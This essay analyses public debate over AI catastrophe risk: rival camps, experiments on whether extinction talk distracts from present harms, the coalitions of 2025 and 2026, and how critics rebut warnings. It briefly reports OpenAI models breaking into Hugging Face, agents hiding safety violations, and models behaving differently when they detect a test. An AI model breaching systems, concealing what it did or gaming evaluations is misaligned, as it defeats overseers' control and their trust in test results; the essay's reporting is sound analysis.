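A third group thinks the real danger is delay. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each group: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the American investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. It examines what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part technology plays, and how much choice people have.

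MIRI argues that everyone loses if a superintelligence has the wrong goals, so governments must together halt or strictly limit its development. Andreessen believes that technology can solve any material problem and that markets spread the benefits. In his manifesto, the heroes are the people who build things, and the obstacles are regulators and pessimists. DAIR wants communities that technology has harmed to help design it and to be free to refuse it. The three could therefore see the same proposed system as a threat to the species, a source of wealth, or another technology imposed on people without their consent.

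Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups treat the future of AI as largely fixed and so narrow the choices open to governments, but their own evidence fits this poorly. They report that DAIR thinks people can reshape AI or reject it, and MIRI asks for a halt, which it would have no reason to do if it thought a halt impossible. One text is also weak evidence of what a whole group thinks, especially for the accelerationists, whose text is one investor's manifesto.

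The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is open about leaning towards AI safety. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024), he reports that he expected to find each field accusing the other of stealing attention, but that the demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues give some reason to qualify this, citing ethics researchers whose concerns others had dismissed as "pet issues" and some who had suffered professionally for raising them. AI safety may also have had less need to make such demands because it was already getting the headlines.

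For Häggström, the central question is whether the existential risk is real. If it is a "ghost story", as Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation called it, money spent on it should go elsewhere. If it is real, trying to silence people who discuss it is reckless. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because showing that the risk is real would not settle how much attention it deserves compared with a biased system that is already denying people loans.

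He also describes three possible alliances. At a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, whom Häggström classifies as an accelerationist, argued alongside the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell against Bengio and Max Tegmark. Émile Torres puts AI safety and accelerationism on the same side, because both grew out of movements that hoped technology would transform humanity. Häggström wants AI safety and AI ethics to unite against the accelerationists.

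### Does talk of extinction distract?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). This complaint is a standard rhetorical reply to warnings, but it also contains a factual claim that researchers can test.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out three ways talk of extinction might distract from present harms: by increasing hype and investment, by giving technology executives a larger part in the debate, or by letting companies steer discussion towards the future. For each one, a critic has to show that the effect occurs, that talk of extinction causes it, and that it draws effort away from present harms. For example, executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could well draw effort away from those harms, but they might have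 been just as prominent if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk changes what individuals worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each treatment group read five headlines with short opening texts about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits of AI. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would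 be.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose rather than fell, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

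In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The results make a large, consistent distraction effect unlikely, but the paper's title states a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports.

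The ratings also did not measure the competition for limited attention that Hilgartner and Bosk described. A participant can rate every risk as serious, but an editor, a foundation or a legislative committee has to choose, and could neglect bias because of talk about extinction even while the public worried about both. Answers given just after reading five headlines also cannot show the effect of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result as evidence about individuals but leaves open the effects on agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

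Evidence about institutions is weaker. Häggström describes a study by Erich Grunewald that found a substantial increase in various signs of attention and funding for AI ethics over the rest of 2023, after that spring's open letters. But ChatGPT had made every question about AI more prominent, so AI ethics might have grown even faster without the letters. Britain's AI Security Institute, which dropped bias as a focus but kept loss of control, looks more like a case of displacement, though ministers intent on national security and growth might have dropped bias anyway. A better test would compare how many grants or hearings similar foundations or committees gave to present harms before and after some of them took up extinction risk.

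### Deep and wide controversies

Attention can also change in kind. For *A tale of two controversies* (2026), Poletti, Marres and colleagues asked experts on AI and society in Britain, France, Germany and Canada, between 2021 and 2023, which controversies of 2012 to 2022 had mattered most. Many answers described "frictions", in which a particular system, such as image-recognition software, caused trouble in a particular workplace or everyday setting. These disputes were deep, with lasting connections to specific topics, whereas controversies over generative AI such as ChatGPT were wide, touching many topics but none closely.

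The researchers think this shift matters for democracy. When a police force installs face-recognition cameras, for example, the people who walk past them have a definite stake, can organise and know whom to complain to. A general worry about AI applies to everybody, so it is harder to hold a particular company or official to account. Extinction is the extreme case, since it would affect everyone equally.

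The timing may exaggerate the contrast. ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of the decade the experts were asked about, so it had little time to cause specific disputes. By 2026, opposition to data centres had added some specific disputes to the wider controversy, with identifiable neighbours, bills and planning votes.

Campaigners have drawn a similar lesson about specific harms. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average and messages about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. In the team's earlier survey of five countries, 57 per cent of people were concerned about AI's effect on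 jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes as marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They and their co-authors say they want to mobilise the public behind policies against AI risk, including catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, though campaign designers do benefit if the movement decides it needs better campaigns. Their summary overstates the result by calling existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, when it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

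Choosing the most compelling of four messages also takes much less commitment than signing a petition. People in the team's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Warnings of extinction can attract an audience. Jacob Coxon's post did so in September 2026, and ControlAI, a British campaign group, got 1.6 million views from one paid collaboration on YouTube. But view counts and message preferences don't measure how many people later took any action.

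If the advice works, campaigns can expand the problem in the way Best described, first winning support over children's chatbots and then asking for limits on superintelligence. But legislators could pass a good law on chatbots and consider the matter closed, and that law would not stop a company from training a more dangerous model.

### The coalitions of 2025 and 2026

The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence brought together scientists, clergy and politicians of left and right. From 26 to 28 January 2026, the Future of Life Institute held a private meeting in New Orleans to agree on a broader programme. A report from The Verge, reposted by the Institute for Family Studies as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), says that about 90 people came and did not know who else was invited until they entered the room.

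*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, parents' groups, Public Citizen, Pause AI and the Seismic Foundation. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader and Susan Rice endorsed it individually. Whittaker also endorsed it, even though she had dismissed existential risk as a ghost story and the text reproduced in *Say No To Reckless AI* repeats the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The alliance that Häggström wanted had partly formed, and it also included unions and churches.

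The partners joined for different reasons. The Institute for Family Studies wanted AI to serve families and American workers, and objected to what it called a "transhumanist project" to supplant them. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, wanted a human in charge, "not a robot and not a chatbot", as Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports. Pause AI wanted development to stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the new allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. One signatory, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, works mainly on fairness and accountability. Its president, Merve Hickok, told the newspaper that money pouring into opposing AI camps had polarised the field and that civil rights needed more attention.

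The Future of Life Institute comes closest to owning this broader problem. It called the meeting, wrote the preamble (according to the agenda in *Keep The Future Human*, 2026), and planned to spend up to $8 million on related advertising. But it depends on partners who agree more easily on principles than on laws.

People who agree on the principle of protecting children are already divided over how to do it. Humans First, a campaign group that began with help from the Center for AI Safety, employs organisers from the left alongside a co-founder of Women for Trump. It supports a Florida bill that would stop children from opening companion chatbot accounts without a parent's consent. Spitfire News, which covered the group's town hall in New York, points out that such a law would probably require adults to prove their age with identity documents, though nearly everyone in the hall had raised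 a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them.

Another disagreement is over whether to stop AI or build it differently. Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations that plans to help design "safe, open, and fair" AI systems. Openness appeals to people who fear corporate power but alarms people who think anyone who can download a powerful model can also remove its safeguards.

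The sharpest conflict is over data centres. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) urges the left to take the dangers seriously without treating construction workers as class traitors. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) explains that these workers have reason to resist a moratorium because data centres give them work, while other union members fear that AI will take their jobs. An electrician who wants humans to stay in charge of AI could still lose a job if Sanders's bill passes. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in September 2026 some unions joined AI companies in a new group that aims to agree standards for data centres with governments.

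## How do critics answer claims of AI catastrophe?

Some critics deny that AI could kill everyone, while others agree that it could but oppose the proposed remedies. Constructionists call both kinds of reply counterrhetoric. In *Vernacular Constituents of Moral Discourse* (1993), Ibarra and Kitsuse urged sociologists to study the language people use when they argue about a problem, and they classified the forms of counterrhetoric. They call a reply "sympathetic" if it accepts some or all of the complaint but resists the call for action, and "unsympathetic" if it rejects both.

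### Nine standard replies

*The Social Construction of a Special Needs Program for Hurricanes* (Tabler, 2008) briefly defines all nine forms. A blog post, *Counter-rhetorics and sympathetic strategies…* (2015), reprints these definitions as a tool for studying how governments and companies keep a problem off the agenda. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Form | What the speaker does | Example |
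|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Naturalising | Accepts the problem as inevitable | "Machines were always going to replace us." |
| Sympathetic | Costs involved | Says the remedy would cost more than it is worth | "A halt would delay new medicines." |
| Sympathetic | Declaring impotence | Wants to act but lacks the means | "We'd slow down if our rivals did." |
| Sympathetic | Perspectivising | Treats the claim as one person's opinion | "You're entitled to your 10 per cent." |
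| Sympathetic | Tactical criticism | Accepts the claim but objects to the campaigners' methods | "Blocking the office gates won't help." |
| Unsympathetic | Antipatterning | Sees isolated incidents, not a wider problem | "One model got out of one badly run test." |
| Unsympathetic | Telling anecdote | Uses a single contrary case to deny the general claim | "Experts once said we'd need no more radiologists." |
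| Unsympathetic | Insincerity | Alleges a hidden motive | "They want to push up the share price." |
| Unsympathetic | Hysteria | Says emotion has replaced judgement | "This is a panic." |

Some people who warn of catastrophe also use the sympathetic forms. For example, an executive who signed the 2023 statement on extinction but says that no company can stop alone is declaring impotence. More evidence of danger will not change that executive's mind, because the executive already accepts the danger.

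Antipatterning and the telling anecdote suit debates about AI catastrophe less well than debates about drink-driving, where critics can cite a driver who always got home safely after four beers. Nobody can offer a case of superintelligence that turned out harmless, so critics have to apply these forms to laboratory tests, smaller incidents or the records of the people making predictions.

### Hirschman and the accelerationists

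In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described three arguments that conservatives had used for two centuries against civil rights, wider voting and the welfare state. Each can be used against a halt in AI development. The perversity argument is that a reform will make the problem worse, in this case because careful companies would stop and careless ones would take the lead. The futility argument is that a reform will change nothing, because somebody would build the machine anyway. The jeopardy argument is that a reform will endanger something valuable that people have already won, here because governments would need powers of surveillance that threaten civil liberties. Hirschman thought people used these arguments too readily, but he accepted that each is sometimes correct.

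Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, combine several forms of counterrhetoric. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen used the counterrhetoric of hysteria by calling fear of AI a moral panic. He compared some promoters of this fear to the "Baptists" who sincerely supported Prohibition. He accused others of insincerity, comparing them to the "bootleggers" who profited from it, because he thought large AI companies would profit from rules that kept out smaller rivals. In his manifesto later that year, he argued from costs, calling deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

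Andreessen's central argument was that the idea of an AI deciding to kill people is a category error, because a program is not alive and wants nothing. This argument fits none of the nine forms. It is a claim about how machines work, and his investments in AI do not affect whether it is true.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several writers argued that warnings of AI catastrophe help sell AI. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) reasons that investors who have paid so much need to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Serazio, a media scholar at Boston College, says the warnings serve this purpose "intentional or not" and allows that the risks can be real. His argument resembles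 the counterrhetoric of insincerity but does not accuse anyone of lying. He also studied more than 70 television advertisements for AI. The ones he describes sell convenience rather than danger, showing AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Companies may pitch AI differently to investors, but showing that warnings raise a company's value would take financial evidence.

Richard Seymour, in Jacobin, makes a similar case with the term "criti-hype", which the historian Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger mean what they say. But he hints at insincerity when he wonders why a senior employee would make an "officially sanctioned" statement of this kind, and at hysteria when he mocks the "excitable" forums where people discuss p(doom).

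Seymour's main argument, like Andreessen's, is that a language model has no more real goals than a thermostat does. In Seymour's view, researchers who say that a model has a goal are describing a regularity in its output, and people who predict catastrophe then treat this description as a cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. Seymour is a left-wing critic of the industry and Andreessen is one of its leading investors, so their politics are a poor guide to whether the argument they share is true.

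The argument for catastrophe does not require AI to have a mind, though Seymour is right that the word "goal" can suggest one where there may be none. A chess program has no wish to win, yet it will protect its queen without a rule telling it to, because its search through possible moves shows that losing the queen usually loses the game. Even if language models have no inner life, experiments are needed to show whether they pursue intermediate aims in this way over long tasks.

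The British science writer Philip Ball criticised the warnings twice. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he calls the claims "hyperventilating", an example of the counterrhetoric of hysteria, but thinks many of the people making them are sincere. He also asks how Hubinger arrived at his probability, a fair question whatever Hubinger's state of mind.

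Ball also reinterprets the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He cites Melanie Mitchell's account that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that OpenAI's engineers could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. He blames the company instead of the machine, much as one could blame road deaths on badly designed cars instead of drunk drivers. This differs from antipatterning, which would mean dismissing the incident as a one-off. However, people who warn of catastrophe also fear that a company will leave a dangerous system unwatched.

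Three weeks later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued that the real objection is to how the debate is framed, not to the probabilities. He wrote that the AI industry has set the terms of debate and "groomed" the public to accept them. But his examples of earlier warnings include those of Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, who did not work for AI companies.

### Critics who welcome the remedy

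Some critics reject or set aside the prediction of extinction but support action against the companies. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) says flatly that AI will not exterminate humanity, but thinks the idea that it could may strengthen the movement against big technology firms. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* objects to giving private companies so much power, whether or not extinction is likely. Neither reply fits Ibarra and Kitsuse's scheme, in which a critic either accepts that the problem exists but resists action, or rejects both.

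An outlet's politics do not predict the form either. Jacobin published two other essays the same September as Seymour's. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely took existential risks seriously and wanted to constrain the industry's power. In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argued that AI was already doing damage and that overstating its abilities had encouraged people to use it in war and health care. If warnings about superintelligence add to that overstatement, Marcetic's point becomes a perversity argument, because the warnings would cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent.

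### Earlier essays

The critics of autumn 2026 repeated much that others had written in 2023 and 2024. Ryan Calo, a law professor writing in Undark in 2023, believed that most signers of the extinction statement were sincere, but he also called doomsaying "great marketing". He expected companies to address a hypothetical threat with vague white papers and workshops, which would cost them far less than repairing the harm AI was doing to workers and the environment. Calo was describing an incentive, which could exist even if nobody acted on it.

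Alex Hanna and Emily Bender were harsher in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They called the scenarios imaginary, the vocabulary "fearmongering" and the companies' behaviour a "maneuver", combining charges of hysteria and insincerity. They also made two checkable claims, the first of which, that language models cannot reason, has since become harder to defend. The second was that outsiders could not test OpenAI's claim that its systems solved problems absent from their training data, because the company would not release the data. That objection holds however capable the models become.

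Richards, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention "pseudo-religious fervor" in their July 2023 essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, but rely mostly on argument. They accept that a superintelligent AI could cause extinction and that some research on the risk is worthwhile, but deny that it should be a global priority, because governments can pass only so many laws each year. In Ibarra and Kitsuse's terms, this is a reply about costs. They add a jeopardy argument, warning that limits on releasing open-source models could make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

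They also compare the case for acting on AI risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero gives infinity, so the wager would justify any sacrifice. This is a good objection to arguments from a minute probability, but a weak one against someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 or 10 per cent, because people insure against much smaller risks without assuming an infinite loss. The comparison therefore depends on the essay's other claim, that extinction is extremely unlikely.

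### Three arguments, step by step

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six colleagues set out three such arguments as numbered premises to judge them on their merits. One colleague, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, but the numbered premises let readers check the reasoning themselves.

The first premise of the distraction argument is that talk of extinction feeds hype, gives executives and companies more influence in the debate, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today.

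Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. For instance, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed the one on catastrophic harm. They reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, and a rule for present systems may also reduce future risks. They concede some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Their objections show that critics have not proved the distraction argument. Distraction may still occur, and the experiments and funding data do not settle whether it does.

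The argument from human frailty runs as follows:

1. AI threatens extinction only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious.
2. If so, reducing those failings reduces the risk.
3. Society already has other reasons to reduce them.
4. If so, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The fourth step is the weakest, because someone who wants to prevent carelessness may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness matter. The first step is also doubtful. Research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their work. A defender can call that combination careless too, but if every accident counts as human frailty, the premise is true by definition and gives no practical guidance. Some failings may also be impossible to correct in time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey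 Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so sharply that at least one group of leading experts must be badly wrong.

The checkpoints argument is the most substantial of the three:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several distinct steps.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to switch it off.
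3. At each step, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Richards and colleagues defend the second premise in detail. They argue that AI depends on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive until machines could do all of this work. They also deny that greater intelligence leads naturally to domination, noting that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped to wipe out many species more intelligent than plants.

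Swoboda and colleagues reply that steps taken after a superintelligence exists offer little protection, because it could hack into weapons systems, persuade people to help it and copy itself before anyone switched it off. This argument depends heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than humans at almost everything. It is less convincing for a system that is only somewhat better at some tasks, which people might catch while it was still weak.

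Swoboda and colleagues think it is more promising to act before a dangerous system is built, but this requires people to recognise the danger in advance and agree not to build the system. No leading lab paused in 2023 when the Future of Life Institute asked. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version of the argument is "don't build one". People who want to prohibit superintelligence recommend the same thing, but they disagree with Pinker about whether anyone has to campaign for it. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides, because OpenAI's engineers could have intervened but did not.

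### Calling critics names

People who warn of catastrophe use the same devices against their critics. Calling a sceptic a shill alleges insincerity. Calling one complacent or "in denial" resembles the counterrhetoric of hysteria, because it attributes a belief to an emotional need instead of answering it. The word "denier" is also borrowed from the climate debate, where the evidence is much more settled. According to Ball, Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that anyone who ignored the experts would be a "moron". Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, writes that left-wing scepticism has "warped" many otherwise hard-headed views, though he argues that current methods are on course to produce human-level AI. Hirschman found that progressives had stock arguments of their own, including the claim that failing to act will bring disaster.

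Identifying the form of a reply is useful mainly because it shows what would answer it. An executive who declares impotence could be answered with a workable agreement between rival companies, and someone who treats a probability as mere opinion could be answered with reasons that other people can check. But the form does not show whether the reply is correct. The counterrhetoric of hysteria was right when used against the accusers in Salem, for example, but would have been wrong if used against William Haddon's warnings on drink-driving.

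## Does AI risk meet the conditions that made environmental problems succeed?

Environmental campaigners have faced many of the same replies, from charges of hysteria to complaints about cost, but some still won laws and treaties. In *Environmental Sociology* (1995, revised 2006), John Hannigan, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, asked what successful environmental claims have in common. Environmental problems resemble AI catastrophe more closely than drink-driving or missing children do, because in Hannigan's view environmental claims depend more on scientific findings and less on moral argument.

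### Three tasks and six conditions

Hannigan divides the work of claims-makers into three tasks.

| Task | What claims-makers do | Main arena | Main kind of proof | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling | Discover the problem, name it and establish its basis | Science | Scientific | Unclear or conflicting evidence |
| Presenting | Attract attention and make the claim legitimate | Mass media | Moral | Low visibility, fading novelty |
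| Contesting | Press for action, mobilise support and defend ownership | Politics | Legal | Co-optation, public fatigue, rival claims |

In the case of acid rain, a fisheries inspector in a remote part of Sweden telephoned the researcher Svante Odén to report that fish were dying as lakes became more acidic. German campaigners later dramatised the damage with the word *Waldsterben*, or forest die-back. The dispute was over what governments would do, and the British government resisted change. Finding evidence of a problem, drawing attention to it and pressing for action can overlap, and people who warn of AI catastrophe are still arguing about the basis of their claim while they ask legislatures to act on it.

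Hannigan then lists six factors as necessary for success:

1. Scientific authority that validates the claim.
2. Popularisers who can turn research into a public claim.
3. Media attention that presents the problem as important and new. (Hannigan's summary has "novel and important", but the main text has "real and important".)
4. Dramatic symbols and pictures.
5. Economic incentives for taking action.
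6. An institutional sponsor that provides legitimacy and continuity.

### The ozone layer

Ozone depletion met all six conditions. The ozone layer shields the Earth from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, and in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in aerosol cans and refrigerators, were destroying it. Nobody could see or feel this happening. In 1985 British scientists reported that the springtime ozone layer over their Antarctic station had become about a third thinner. A 1988 report by the American agencies NASA and NOAA provided what Hannigan calls the first hard evidence that CFCs were responsible.

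Rowland also popularised the theory and campaigned for a ban on CFCs in aerosols. At first only the Californian press took much notice. Coverage widened after people connected the theory with reports linking vinyl chloride, another gas in aerosol cans, to cancer. NASA's satellite pictures of a "hole" over Antarctica made the issue dramatic. Ozone thins gradually towards the pole, but the bands of colour in the pictures made the hole look as if it had an edge.

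Chemical companies fought the claim that CFCs damage the ozone layer for years. But in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, publicly supported international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The UN Environment Programme acted as sponsor and organised the negotiations that led to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, several months before the report that Hannigan treats as the turning point. People who want early action on AI could cite this as a precedent, although the negotiators already had a decade of chemical research, a measured loss of ozone and a remedy that most consumers would hardly notice.

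### Four of the six conditions

AI catastrophe clearly has popularisers, both eminent researchers and full-time campaigners. Bengio's speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026 is enough to meet this condition.

The media condition is also met, at least in the version that requires novelty. On 1 July 2026, Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported a UN panel's warning that there was no guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm. If the media must present the problem as real, the condition is only partly met, because writers such as Philip Ball still call the problem a fantasy.

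The condition about symbols and pictures is partly met. Campaigners have stories such as the paperclip maximizer, but no picture comparable to the coloured maps of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Editors have to use other pictures, and two examples from 2026 don't show what people fear. In July, Tech Policy Press illustrated Salvaggio (2026), *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, with a photograph of a humanoid robot running through a trade fair. In November, EconoTimes illustrated *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* with a picture of a data centre's cooling plant.

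The UN vote that EconoTimes reported suggests that sponsorship, too, is only partly met. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, so more countries opposed the draft or abstained than supported it. The United States and the European Union both objected. The disagreement was about the UN's role, not about whether AI is dangerous. But American support had been important to the Montreal Protocol, and a sponsor without it has much less influence. National institutes have changed their names and remits, which suggests that they have not provided much continuity either.

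### Who speaks for the science?

On climate change, governments rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. A full cycle takes six or seven years, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later.

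AI has no exact equivalent, although two bodies now do part of the same work. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who distrusts estimates of the probability of extinction. Sayash Kapoor, who shares that distrust, was in the writing group. Because people with such different views helped to produce it, the report is better evidence of common ground than an open letter, although it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any one contributor's views.

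Governments have less influence over the International AI Safety Report than over the IPCC's reports. Their nominees gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion and made no specific policy recommendations. This independence lets the writers publish every year, with shorter updates in between, such as the one reported in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. It also leaves ministers free to ignore the findings. The 29 countries that nominated experts include China, India and Britain, but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters.

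Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They wrote that the evidence on future risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, whereas there is robust data on some present harms. Computer Weekly reported that the experts who worked on the report's 2024 interim version disagreed about how likely extreme risks were. Unlike the 1988 ozone report, which helped to settle a dispute about causes, the AI report mostly describes a dispute that is still unresolved.

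The newer body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. It looks more like the IPCC, because the Assembly appointed its 40 members, who come from every region. However, they serve as individuals, and their findings do not need UN approval. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, and its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

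Critics already dispute the panel's authority. Salvaggio objects that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel is close to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A clearer weakness is that Bengio chairs the older body and co-chairs the newer one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups.

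AI risk therefore partly meets the condition of scientific authority. Experts from many countries have agreed that governments should take the risk seriously, but they have not agreed on how likely a catastrophe is.

### A harm that nobody can sample

A stronger panel would still lack the kind of evidence that scientists had about ozone. They could measure the air over the same station year after year and test in a laboratory how chlorine reacts with ozone. The skin cancers that further thinning would cause were still in the future, but the forecast started from a quantity that other scientists could measure, and the chemistry would be the same in 2030 as in 1985.

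Researchers cannot sample a superintelligence, so they study today's systems and then have to argue that later ones will behave in similar ways. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 is the most important sample so far. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explains that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal its makers did not intend, can act on that goal, and works in a setting where nothing stops it. He said that all three conditions had been present in "a real system, not a laboratory".

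The panel's immediate lesson from the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. The incident is like a single ozone reading from one station. It shows that a small loss of control can happen, but not how often one will happen or whether one would become a catastrophe with a more capable system.

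Tests of AI also have a weakness that air samples lack, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a reassuring result may mean only that the model detected the test.

These difficulties affect what scientists can honestly claim. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to ask companies for evidence of safety. But scientists could say the same of most technologies, so the statement gives little idea of how likely a catastrophe is. The claim that CFCs were destroying ozone was much more specific, and measurements could have refuted it.

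Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. With AI, that evidence might not arrive until a catastrophe happens. The ozone negotiators faced a milder version of the dilemma because they could monitor the ozone layer and tighten the treaty as they learned more, which they did from 1990.

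### Who profits from caution?

DuPont could accept limits on CFCs because it had substitutes to sell. AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable models, and the largest incentives favour building them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before managing risks. In the Security Council speech, Bengio said the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but describe themselves as locked in a race.

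Some firms do gain from caution. Compulsory testing would bring customers to companies that test AI systems, such as the British firm Advai, an industry reviewer of the 2026 safety report. Large developers may also benefit from regulation, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales than a small rival. Marc Andreessen was referring to this advantage when he wrote about "bootleggers". Customers will also pay more for an AI agent that does not delete their files or break into another company's network.

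These incentives support only some remedies. If governments stopped companies from training large models, testing firms would lose business because they would have fewer new models to test. Customers pay to avoid failures that would hurt them in particular, but have little reason to pay extra for a small reduction in a risk that everybody shares. The economic condition is therefore partly met for testing and security, but not for a halt to training.

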